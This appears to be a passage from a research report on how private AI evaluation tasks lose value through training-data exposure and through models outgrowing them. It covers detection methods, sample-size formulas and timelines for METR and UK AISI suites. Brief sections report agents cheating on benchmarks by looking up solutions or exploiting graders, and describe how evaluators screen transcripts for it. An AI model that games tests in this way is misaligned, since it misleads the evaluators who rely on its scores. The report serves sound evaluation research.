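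A model that can recite a patch might have solved the task without remembering it, so recitation alone does not prove that exposure raised the score. The best evidence that memory raised scores is a group of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require an "edit_only" parameter that is not mentioned in the bug report. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1, and added it.

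OpenAI does not estimate how many points exposure added. If GPT-5.2 passed all 31 tasks only because of memory, they would account for 6.2 points of its score, and memory may have helped on other tasks as well. In the same audit, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Many had tests that accepted only one particular implementation or checked for features that the bug report did not mention. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without prior knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

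These faults made exposure more helpful, because a model could recall details that the instructions omitted. A leak would probably help less on a private task with complete instructions. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

### Experiments that try to isolate exposure

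An audit can show that a model has memorized test material, but measuring how much this raises its scores requires a comparison. The early experiments used short questions with fixed answers. They include the 2023 experiment with reworded test questions, described earlier, and GSM1k, a private set of arithmetic problems made to match a public one. *NitiBench+* reports that several model families scored up to 13% lower on the private set. Both experiments tested older models and involved no tools or long sequences of steps.

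In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, the nearest successor for agents, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept each SWE-bench Verified task but changed how it looked. They rewrote the bug reports, renamed the projects' files and functions, reordered the code and rephrased the part near the bug. For example, a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The software translated the agent's commands back to the original names, so the bug and the tests stayed the same. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models, and of the four changes, renaming lowered them the most.

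Disguising a project might simply make it harder to understand, so Chen and colleagues applied the same disguises to bugs reported after the models' release. The agents again took more steps, but their pass rates held up. This is the best available evidence that the drop on the older tasks comes from familiarity and not just clumsy naming.

However, the familiarity may be with the code rather than the tasks. A model trained on Django's source code thousands of times can locate the relevant code even for a bug it has never seen. The newer bugs come from SWE-rebench, which covers many projects, most of them less popular than those in SWE-bench, so the agents had less of this general knowledge to draw on. The 6 to 14 points therefore combine memory of the tasks with knowledge of popular code. Only memory of the task would matter for one like freight billing, written from scratch around an unpublished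 program.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026) did the opposite in *BenchChecker*, removing the tasks a model had probably seen. They looked for signs that a project was in the training data and checked whether its code still contained the repair at the model's training cutoff. For the leading entry on SWE-bench Verified, this left 174 of the 500 tasks, and the pass rate fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. The largest overall fall among the ten leading entries was 11.8% of the original score.

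The effect was greater on longer tasks. On bugs that Wu and colleagues list as taking people one to four hours, all ten entries lost more than 20% of their original pass rate, compared with less than 10% on shorter bugs. This matters to custodians, whose most valuable tasks are long. But only 25 of the longer bugs remained after filtering. The leading entry went from 19 passes in 42 to 9 in 25, a difference that chance could easily produce. The ten entries are not independent evidence, because they attempted the same bugs and mostly used related models. The remaining bugs may also be harder, because a repair that later disappeared from a project was probably in code that its programmers kept rewriting.

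The effect shrank over time. For the best entry with each model, the score fell by 42.5% for 2023 models and by 5.2% for 2025 models. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better. The smaller effect also fits the formula at the start of this section, since knowing some of the answers adds little when a model can already solve most of the tasks. Exposure would therefore be most misleading for tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which are the ones an evaluator needs in order to rule out a dangerous capability.

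A simpler method compares tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff. According to *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), the 2023 paper that introduced SWE-bench claimed that difficulty did not depend on when a bug was resolved. Later comparisons gave conflicting results. In *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025), a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote tests that reproduce reported bugs. It succeeded on 42.7% of bugs newer than the model's cutoff, notably less than on two older benchmarks. The paper suggests that contamination may be the cause, but notes that the newer bugs come from 152 mostly less popular projects.

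*Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) found the reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on compiler bugs fixed after their release than on earlier ones. But the later group may have contained fewer difficult bugs. Experts also reviewed one of the two agent programs' repairs for the later bugs and rejected every one that had passed the tests. In both studies, the old and new tasks differed in more than their dates.

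The most direct estimate of how much seeing an answer helps comes from agents that found answers during a test. On MedXpertQA, the search agent studied by Wang and colleagues correctly answered 17 of the 23 questions whose answers it had found online, or 74%, far above its average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it got every such question right. Finding a page with the question but not the answer did not consistently help. Agents found answers too rarely to change the overall score much. The 17 correct answers added at most 0.7 points to the score on all 2,450 MedXpertQA questions.

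### Why these effects do not give a decay rate

SWE-bench Verified appeared in August 2024, and OpenAI gave up on it 18 months later. Most of the fixes its tasks ask for were online before 2023, so models could have learned them before the benchmark existed. The 18 months therefore show how long the problem took to become serious and obvious enough for OpenAI to act, rather than how long the benchmark stayed valid.

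A private task would follow a different timetable. If a developer logs a freight billing task during a test in March, the log cannot raise the score of the model being tested, which has already finished training. It can raise only a later model's score, and only if the developer trains on the log. The delay could be a few weeks or several years, and could differ between developers.

A custodian also cannot work out the rate by watching scores rise. With a slope of 1 and a horizon that doubles every 131 days, if a model passes freight billing 20% of the time, its successor a year later should pass it 63% of the time without any leak. If the successor passes 70% of the time instead, the additional 7 points might be due to exposure, but progress two months ahead of the trend would produce the same score.

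More data of the same kind would not help, because a task's age is simply the model's release date minus the date when the author wrote the task. Let T be the release date and c the date of writing, both in years. Suppose that general progress adds a to the log-odds of a pass each year, that authors make their tasks harder by d each year, and that exposure adds e for each year of a task's age. Then, apart from a constant,

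log-odds = aT − dc + e(T − c) = (a + e)T − (d + e)c

The scores determine only the sums a + e and d + e, no matter how many the custodian collects. In the freight billing example, a + e is about 1.9. The data would fit equally well if progress accounted for all of it, or if progress accounted for 1.4 and exposure for 0.5. Demographers have the same difficulty separating the effects of age, birth year and the current year.

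Exposure could also distort the trend. As abstractapplic points out, later models can have more of the tasks in their training data than earlier ones, but never fewer. Any inflation would therefore tend to be greatest for the newest models and make progress look faster than it is.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of how benchmarks age, covering 60 text benchmarks. It measured saturation by how close the top five models' scores were, relative to the noise in those scores. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the increase with age was not statistically significant. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones.

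Akhtar and colleagues argue from this that secrecy alone does not keep a benchmark useful. They are probably right, because a task can become too easy for models even if it never leaks. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a substantial benefit from secrecy. They also do not estimate how quickly exposure itself reduces a benchmark's value.

To measure the effect of exposure, a custodian would have to control it. It could write a large batch of tasks at once, choose half at random to use in ordinary evaluations, and hold the other half in reserve. A year later, it would test the same new model on the used tasks and some of the reserved ones. Both groups would have the same age and, on average, the same difficulty, so a persistent gap between them would be due to exposure. Models from developers that had never received the used tasks would provide a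 second check. The custodian would need a dated record of who had received each task, and enough tasks to distinguish the gap from noise. Each comparison would also use up part of the reserve, because running those tasks exposes them.

No custodian appears to have published an experiment like this, and there seems to be no published half-life for private agent tasks. A half-life could be defined as the time until half the tasks are compromised for a given developer. If a constant share of the remaining tasks were compromised each year, the half-life would be 6.6 years at 10% a year and just under two years at 30%. Leaks are unlikely to be that steady, though, because one training run on a month of evaluation logs could expose a whole suite at once. A custodian would therefore learn more from the yearly chance of such an event than from a half-life.

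## How can a custodian tell that a task has been compromised?

A custodian usually cannot inspect a developer's training data, so it has to look for signs of a leak on the web, in the model's behavior, or in its scores. Each check can detect only some kinds of leak. Several also send task material to a developer, which risks causing a leak.

### Reading transcripts

In a transcript, the sign of a leak is that the agent knows something it could not have learned from the files it was given. Suppose the freight billing bug affects only shipments that cross midnight. A programmer would normally find this pattern by comparing some wrong charges. If an agent opens the right function with its first command and rewrites the midnight rule without having looked at any charges, the custodian should wonder how it knew. The agent may just have guessed well, since date boundaries are a common source of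 bugs. Guessing would be a much less plausible explanation if the agent mentioned the grader's threshold of 495 correct charges.

CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where a model obtains information that improperly reveals the solution. It screens transcripts with language models, which follow a rubric listing the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count. The rubric also includes a category for other kinds of cheating and a flag for unintended solutions. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. It found cheating in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs, and at a rate of 0.3%, a random sample of 100 transcripts would contain no cases about 74% of the time.

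*OWE-Bench* (2026) reviewed all 2,912 trials of its 26 long engineering tasks and set eight scores to zero because they came from exploits. Six of the eight were lookups in a computer-aided design task. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 percentage points. It cautions that seeing no exploit attempts does not establish that there were none.

Transcripts are good evidence about searches and stolen files, because those leave commands behind, but much weaker evidence about memory. A model that remembers the repair may type the same commands as a very good engineer, and the developer may not show the custodian the model's reasoning. Reviewing a transcript reveals nothing new to the tested model's developer, but if the reviewing model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the task too, perhaps for the first time. A custodian can avoid this by running an open-weight reviewer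 on its own machines.

### Web searches and canary strings

A custodian can search the web to check whether someone has posted a task. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 20 public SWE-bench tasks, using 40 queries and one search service on one day. For 35 of the queries, the top ten results included a page linked to the task. Seven queries led directly to the solution, and another 23 led to part of it. Hits were expected because the tasks were public, but they show that a search can find a task that is online.

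If a web search found text from a private task, that would be a serious warning, although it would not show that any model had trained on the page. Finding nothing is less informative, because search engines do not index developers' logs, private chats or the training tasks that vendors sell. The search company also sees the query, and the largest one, Google, trains frontier models. A custodian should therefore search for an invented company name or an unusual file name from the task rather than a description of the bug.

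A canary string is a unique, meaningless piece of text that a custodian plants in a task to recognise it later. As *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) explains, developers can search for the string and filter out the data that contains it, and a model that produces the string has probably memorised some of that data. The filtering works only if the developer cooperates, because one that wanted to train on the tasks could delete the string.

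*AgentFairBench* checks a model's output for its 28-character canary in two steps. The software first looks for the string, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. It then slides a window of the same length along the output and flags any stretch within about four edits of the canary. On 528 pieces of clean text it flagged nothing, and the closest match had a similarity of 0.31, against a threshold of 0.85. Missed leaks are a bigger worry than false alarms, because a paraphrase of the task would not carry the string. The paper calls the canary a "tripwire" rather than a test for contamination.

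The same string also appears in the public repository and on every private item, so a match would rarely show which of the two had leaked. A custodian could instead give each developer's copy of the freight billing task a different string, in a file the agent is likely to open. If a later model produced one of these strings in an unrelated conversation, the custodian would know whose copy had leaked. But an odd string also helps a model recognise that it is taking a test.

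### Asking the model what it remembers

A custodian can ask a model to continue the first lines of the instructions, or to say what is wrong with the shipping firm's program. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that patient questioning can extract a lot. The custodian then needs a rule for what counts as a match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, the model reproduces the whole question. At the next, it also reproduces the answer options or the accompanying passage, and at the highest, it gives the reference answer as well.

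Even the highest level can produce false matches. WinoGrande, a public language test, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that has seen one sentence can probably construct the other. All four models in the study, including two that had almost no matches on other benchmarks, recovered between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande's test set. Custodians who publish a sample task from a family face the same problem, because a model may be able to work out a private task from the published one.

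This check can also disclose the most about a task. In a thorough version, like OpenAI's, the model that asks the questions receives the solution. The developer of the model being questioned can also see from every prompt which text the custodian cares about. These questions need the same protection against data retention as the test itself.

A clean result is hard to interpret, because the probe may simply be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out what detection depends on. Let α be the share of tasks that leaked, m the number of tasks probed, and e the average difference between the probe's scores on seen and unseen tasks, in standard deviations. To find a leak four times in five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the custodian needs roughly

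m = (2.49 / (α × e))²

With 15% of tasks leaked and e equal to 1, that is 275 tasks. This is only a first estimate. Shihab and colleagues tried the formula's sample sizes in nine experiments that passed their validity checks, and the formula failed in all nine. They also found that exact copies of a text leave a stronger trace than paraphrases.

Even a perfect probe for the private text would miss training on a public counterpart. Suppose the author took the freight billing bug from an open-source program, invented the shipping firm and wrote new instructions. A model trained on the open-source fix cannot recite those instructions, which were not in its training data, but it has already learned the repair. The custodian would do better to ask the model about the open-source bug, which also reveals less about the private task because that text is already public. Even this would not detect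 that a developer had trained its model on 300 similar billing programs, because such training teaches a skill and may leave no particular text to recite.

*LeakScale* (2026) found that the effects of exposure carried over to questions with different wording. It concluded that an auditor needs both evidence of exposure and an estimate of its effect on the score.

### Comparing old tasks with parallel ones

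A custodian can estimate how much a compromise has affected a model's score by writing parallel tasks, which match the old ones in skill and difficulty, and seeing whether the model does worse on them. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested a version of this on short questions. They compared scores on original and paraphrased questions for small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on leaked questions. Training on the leaked test opened an average gap of 18.7 percentage points, and the method flagged six of eight of these models. It flagged neither of two models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions.

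The method flagged none of the eight models trained on the paraphrases, which did 9 points worse on the original wording. Only a comparison with newly written questions revealed the leak, with a gap of 33 points. For agent tasks, this suggests that changing the shipping firm's name and the file names would not be enough to catch a model that had learned the idea behind the bug.

Parallel tasks may also be harder or easier than the originals. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases because rewording had made the questions harder. Xiao and Cheng corrected for this by subtracting a clean model's score gap. For a private task, the clean model could come from a developer that never received the task. *The Wording Effect* (2026) adds that rewording flips results in both directions, so a model may also fail the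 original and pass the variant. A single failed parallel task is therefore very weak evidence that the original was compromised.

Each use of this check also exposes part of the reserve.

### Tasks that became easier for one model

The last check needs no new tasks. The custodian predicts how a model should do on each task from its results on all the others, and looks for surprises. Exam boards do this with item response theory, which places test-takers and questions ("items") on one scale. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability of a pass is

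p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model passes half the time. METR's time-horizon formula has the same shape, but takes the difficulty from human times. Here b comes from the results themselves.

Item drift is a change in an item's difficulty, b, over time. Differential item functioning means that b differs between two groups of test-takers of equal ability. If only one developer had the freight billing task, its models would do better on it than equally able rival models, which is differential item functioning. If the solution appeared on the open web, the task would gradually become easier for every new model, which is drift. But the port authority could cause the same drift by making its tariffs easier to find. Chen (2020), in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, notes the same ambiguity in exams,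 where a question's difficulty can change because it leaked or because schools changed the curriculum. Chen's method monitors many questions at once and balances the risk of flagging sound ones against the risk of keeping leaked ones.

Suppose earlier results put the difficulty of the freight billing task at 1.5. Two new models, A and B, both have an ability of 0.5 based on other tasks, so each should pass with probability 1 / (1 + e^1), or 27%. The custodian runs each model eight times. B passes twice, as expected. A passes seven times, which gives odds of 7 to 1 and log-odds of 1.95. This implies a difficulty of 0.5 − 1.95 = −1.45 for A, almost three units easier than for the other models. If the custodian's records show that only A's developer had received the task before, the custodian can reasonably suspect a leak.

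If the eight runs were independent, a result this good would happen by chance about once in 1,600 times. But repeated runs are far from independent. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs. In the extreme case, eight runs carry no more information than one, and A's result has a 27% chance. The custodian would then expect about 11 results this good among 40 intact tasks of this difficulty. A flag is therefore a reason to read the transcripts and try a parallel task before deciding whether to retire the flagged one.

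Models of equal overall ability also have different strengths. Zheng and Yang (2026) examined five public benchmarks in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* and found questions that consistently favoured some model families over others, even after allowing for several kinds of ability. The patterns reappeared in a separate half of the models. Claude Opus 4.6's success on METR's optimisation tasks may be an example. A custodian should therefore compare a suspicious task with others of the same kind, not just with the whole suite.

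If every leading developer has trained on a task, however, its results do not look unusual. The task gets a low difficulty estimate (b), because, as *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out, estimated difficulty can also reflect familiarity. The comparison needs some models that have not seen the task. Xiao and Cheng tried to find such models by release date, but 9 of the 11 benchmarks in one dataset had none. A custodian with a dated record of who received each task is in a much better position to identify them.

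Researchers have only recently applied these methods to AI benchmarks. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted the Rasch model to 250 security tasks and identified 66 that even its strongest agent is expected to fail more than half the time. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used differential item functioning to look for questions whose difficulty changed when translated. Xiao and Cheng's study is the closest to leak detection, but it used short public questions. No custodian seems to have published such an analysis of private agent tasks. Outsiders usually cannot do one, because it requires each model's result on each task, and custodians often release only totals.

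### How many tasks does it take?

Suppose a custodian compares n old tasks with n new ones. At a pass rate near 50%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(0.5/n). To detect a true gap d with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the gap must be 2.8 standard errors wide (1.96 + 0.84). Each set therefore needs

n = 2.8² × 0.5 / d² = 3.92 / d²

The table gives this number, and what repeated runs and matched pairs could save under assumptions explained below it.

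| Gap to detect | Independent sets, one run | Independent sets, eight runs | Matched pairs, eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 1,089 | 771 | 241 |
| 10 points | 392 | 278 | 87 |
| 20 points | 98 | 69 | 22 |
| 30 points | 44 | 31 | 10 |

Running each task repeatedly helps only a little. The second column of numbers assumes GPT-5's pattern on METR's tasks, with a third always passed, a third always failed and the rest treated as passed half the time. Two thirds of the variance then comes from which tasks are in each set, and rerunning them does not reduce it. For a 10-point gap, unlimited runs would lower the number of tasks needed only from 392 to 261.

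Matched pairs can remove that variance if each new task is a close twin of an old one. With perfect twins and eight runs of each task, about 16 pairs would be enough to detect a 10-point difference. The last column assumes imperfect twins, whose true pass rates differ by a standard deviation of 30 points for reasons unrelated to compromise.

Closely matched comparison tasks are hard to make. Yang and colleagues matched SWE-bench bugs with other bugs from the same projects, of similar date and size, and asked models which files needed changing. After they removed pairs whose bug reports gave the answer away, 100 pairs remained. GPT-4.1 named a correct file within three guesses for 71% of the benchmark bugs and 61% of the matched bugs, but the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap ran from −3 to +23 points. Two unrelated sets of 100 bugs would have given an interval about as wide, so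 the matching added almost no precision.

Paraphrases make closer twins, and the closer the twin, the fewer pairs the custodian needs. Xiao and Cheng could detect gaps of 3.4 to 5 points with 659 to 1,032 pairs of questions. If agent tasks behaved the same way, a custodian could detect gaps of about 8 to 11 points with 200 pairs, but only gaps of 20 to 29 points with 30 pairs. Closer twins also miss more kinds of leak, because a model that has learned the idea behind a task will also pass a paraphrase of it.

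Most suites of long tasks are too small for these checks to detect a moderate leak. In the earlier example, a model that had seen solutions to 30 of 200 tasks gained 6 points, and detecting that gain would take two sets of 1,089 tasks each. With 200 tasks in each set, the smallest detectable gap is 14 points. For the 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original suite, the formula gives 53 points. The formula exaggerates somewhat for gaps that large, but a comparison with 14 new tasks would still reliably reveal only a leak that made the model certain to pass nearly all the old ones. METR's refit without its public tasks had a similar weakness, because a handful of tasks determined one model's result.

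A leak is much easier to detect if the custodian knows which tasks may have leaked. On the 30 leaked tasks, the gap was 40 points, and detecting a gap that large takes only about 25 tasks in each set. If the custodian's records showed that those 30 tasks had gone to a developer that had not promised to delete them, comparing them with 30 parallel tasks would probably expose the leak, provided the tasks did not all come from a few families.

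## How soon do models outgrow the tasks?

A task can expire even if it stays secret, because models eventually become good enough to pass it every time. METR's suites and the simulated networks of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provide the two clearest records of how long this takes.

### METR's first two suites

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, using 170 tasks. Most of the tasks that determined the result took people 8 hours or less. This left plenty of room to measure longer horizons, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a horizon of 56 minutes. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to 21 hours.

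In January 2026 METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. For the leading models, this gain in precision lasted about three weeks. The new suite came out on January 29, and on February 20 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and an upper bound of 60-odd hours, more than five times the estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks in the suite that take people over 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

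The upper bound rose so far because of how METR calculates it. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR randomly draws task families with replacement, then tasks, then attempts, and refits the curve to each new sample. When a model passes nearly every task, the few it fails determine how high its horizon can go. If those tasks all belong to three of the 80 or so families, about one sample in 21 will contain none of them, and the fitted horizon in those samples will be much higher because hardly any failures are left to limit it. A 95% interval excludes only the highest 2.5% of samples, so some of these extreme values stay inside it. The lower bound is steadier because dozens of shorter tasks still show that the model can do at least that much.

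It was also uncertain how long the hardest tasks take humans, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had no better suite for six months, until Kinniment and colleagues presented the replacement, TH2, on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. The longest reportedly take about 200 hours, or five working weeks.

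### A formula for useful life

If a model's horizon is h₀ today and doubles every D months, then after t months the leading model's horizon is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

Let L be the human time of the longest tasks in the suite. The horizon reaches L when 2^(t/D) = L/h₀, so

useful life = D × log₂(L / h₀)

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours and the suite's longest tasks take 200, the horizon must double log₂ 5, or about 2.3, more times to reach them. That would take 8.4 months, from November 20 to about the start of August 2027. METR's own extrapolation reportedly has models outgrowing the suite in July, close enough to suggest a similar calculation.

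The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Across the reported interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, useful life runs from 4.9 to 11.4 months. The "work week" is also a loose, second-hand figure, but an error in it changes the result less. With a horizon of 30 hours the suite would last 9.9 months, and with 50 hours it would last 7.2 months.

Human times can also be wrong. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if the same error affects every task, it multiplies both L and h₀, and their ratio stays the same. The forecast gets worse only if the times of the longest tasks are off by more than the others, which can happen when a custodian measures the short tasks and estimates the long ones.

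Custodians gain little time by writing longer tasks, because a suite's useful life grows only with the logarithm of its longest tasks' length. Doubling that length from 200 hours to 400 adds one doubling time, or 3.6 months. Each month spent building the suite also shortens its useful life by a month, because models keep improving. A suite that has 8.4 months left when work on it begins, and takes six months to build, has 2.4 months left when it is first used.

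### Different uses, different lives

The formula puts the end of a suite's life at the point where the best model passes half of the longest tasks. Some uses end well before that and others continue after it. Let p be the highest pass rate on the longest tasks that the evaluator can accept. With β as the slope of METR's curve, the formula becomes

useful life = D × [ log₂(L / h₀) + (1/β) × log₂( p / (1 − p) ) ]

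The table applies this to 200-hour tasks and a 40-hour horizon, with a slope of 1.

| Highest acceptable pass rate on 200-hour tasks | Horizon at that point | Useful life with a 3.6-month doubling | With doublings of 4.9 to 2.1 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 hours | 1.2 months | 1.6 to 0.7 months |
| 50% | 200 hours | 8.4 months | 11.4 to 4.9 months |
| 80% | 800 hours | 15.6 months | 21.2 to 9.1 months |

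The first row matters to an evaluator who wants to rule out a capability. A model with a 40-hour horizon should already pass a 200-hour task one time in six, and just five weeks of progress would raise that to one in five. An evaluator who only wants to rank the leading models could keep using the same tasks for more than a year. The order of the rows doesn't depend on the slope, but the exact figures do, and METR has had little chance to measure slopes for tasks this long.

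### Checking the formula against the earlier suites

The formula would have overestimated how long both of METR's earlier suites would last. In March 2025, the best estimate of the doubling time was 196 days. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon to 8 hours takes 3.1 doublings, so the formula would have forecast about 20 months, or mid-November 2026. METR published Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon after 11 months.

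In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling every 131 days and put Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes on the new suite. At that rate, the time horizon would have tripled to 16 hours in 208 days. METR posted its warning about readings above 16 hours after 99 days. A forecast made in January would probably have been further off, since METR had not yet named 16 hours as the ceiling and the suite contains tasks of over 20 hours.

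Part of the error came from using a doubling time averaged over several years while progress was speeding up. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, which would have given a forecast of 141 days. Opus 4.5 was also about two months old when the suite was released, and counting from the model's release instead brings the forecast to around 80 days, a little shorter than the actual 99. The formula seems usable with a recent doubling time and the right starting date, although the evidence is only two suites from one organisation.

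The 3.6-month doubling time for TH2 is recent, so there is less reason to expect such a large error again. If the suite lasted only half as long as the formula predicts, METR would need its successor by the end of March 2027. A custodian that knows the horizon at which readings become unreliable should also use that horizon instead of the length of the longest task. If TH2's readings became unreliable at 100 hours, its useful life would fall from 8.4 months to 4.8.

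Even people who follow these numbers closely have made forecasts that were too low and too high. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that it would be over 100 hours. The reported horizon of a work week lies between the two forecasts, though it comes from a different suite.

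### Does a longer task stay harder?

The formula also assumes that a 200-hour task is much harder than a 40-hour one. METR tries to ensure this by requiring each task to be a coherent piece of work. It would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since they could be done separately. Cotra doubts that many very long tasks can meet this standard. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among people, but a month of software work is routinely divided. Cotra suspects that most projects of many months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

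Suppose a 200-hour task consists of five 40-hour parts, and a model with a 40-hour horizon passes each part half the time. If it gets one attempt at each, it completes all five only 3% of the time. If it can tell when a part has failed and make up to three attempts, it passes each part 87.5% of the time and the whole task 51% of the time. By the 50% standard, the task's useful life would then already be over when it was built.

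Cotra expects this kind of division to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Even so, custodians have reason to be wary of building long tasks from separable pieces that each have a good test. Such tasks are easier to write and grade, but they may expire much sooner than the time humans need to complete them would suggest.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

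AISI measures how well models carry out cyberattacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second.

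Mythos Preview could not complete another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. A later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models, and it then built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved it in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.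 GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards and a misconfiguration gave them more initial access than it had intended. But a leak is a very unlikely explanation, because the models succeeded the first time AISI tested them on Zero Energy. A leak is harder to rule out for The Last Ones, which AISI had already run on at least eight earlier models and described in a paper. Zero Energy is thus the best available example of a task that expired while still secret, since it was never useful for ruling out a capability in the leading models.

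Zero Energy was still worth building. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to place both models at its "Critical" level of cyber capability, and an easier range could not have provided that evidence. Zero Energy also separates these two models from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. It has not yet produced a result between those extremes, so it gave AISI no warning that a success was close. The Last Ones gave more warning because AISI counts the steps each model completes. Before any model had finished that range, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22.

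AISI's estimates of the doubling time have shortened, as have the lives of its ranges. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon on cyber tasks doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the 80% horizon was 4.7 months, and the next models improved faster than that too (Help Net Security describes the trend in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). A custodian who planned on the November figure would have had to cut every forecast of useful life by about 40% three months later.

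A range can also become too easy without a new model, if an existing model is given more computing. AISI gave each attempt at The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit. AISI expects larger budgets to bring further gains. A failure therefore shows only that the model couldn't do the task with the computing the custodian paid for, and an attacker might pay for more.

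### Uses that last longer

A suite that the leading models have outgrown can still measure weaker ones. AISI uses The Last Ones to follow open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2025 these lagged the leading models by 6 to 10 months on AISI's internal tests, and the gap has since narrowed. Any lag adds to a task's useful life, so TH2 would last about a year if open-weight models were four months behind. This extra use costs the custodian almost nothing, but it does not help with the decisions that developers and governments face first, which concern the newest models.

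Old tasks also preserve the early part of a trend, but saturation limits this use. To extend the trend, METR needs to estimate the newest model's horizon, and it cannot do so precisely with a saturated suite.

Tasks that are hard to verify may last much longer. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Developers train models largely on work that a program can check, so one would expect slower progress on other work.

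Even among software tasks, agents outgrow some much sooner than others. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes agents completing projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but doing much worse when they need strategic judgment. Cotra thought in March that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on certain extremely well-specified tasks. At the current pace, a new 200-hour task of that kind would have lasted less than 3.6 months, compared with 8.4 months for a typical task in November.

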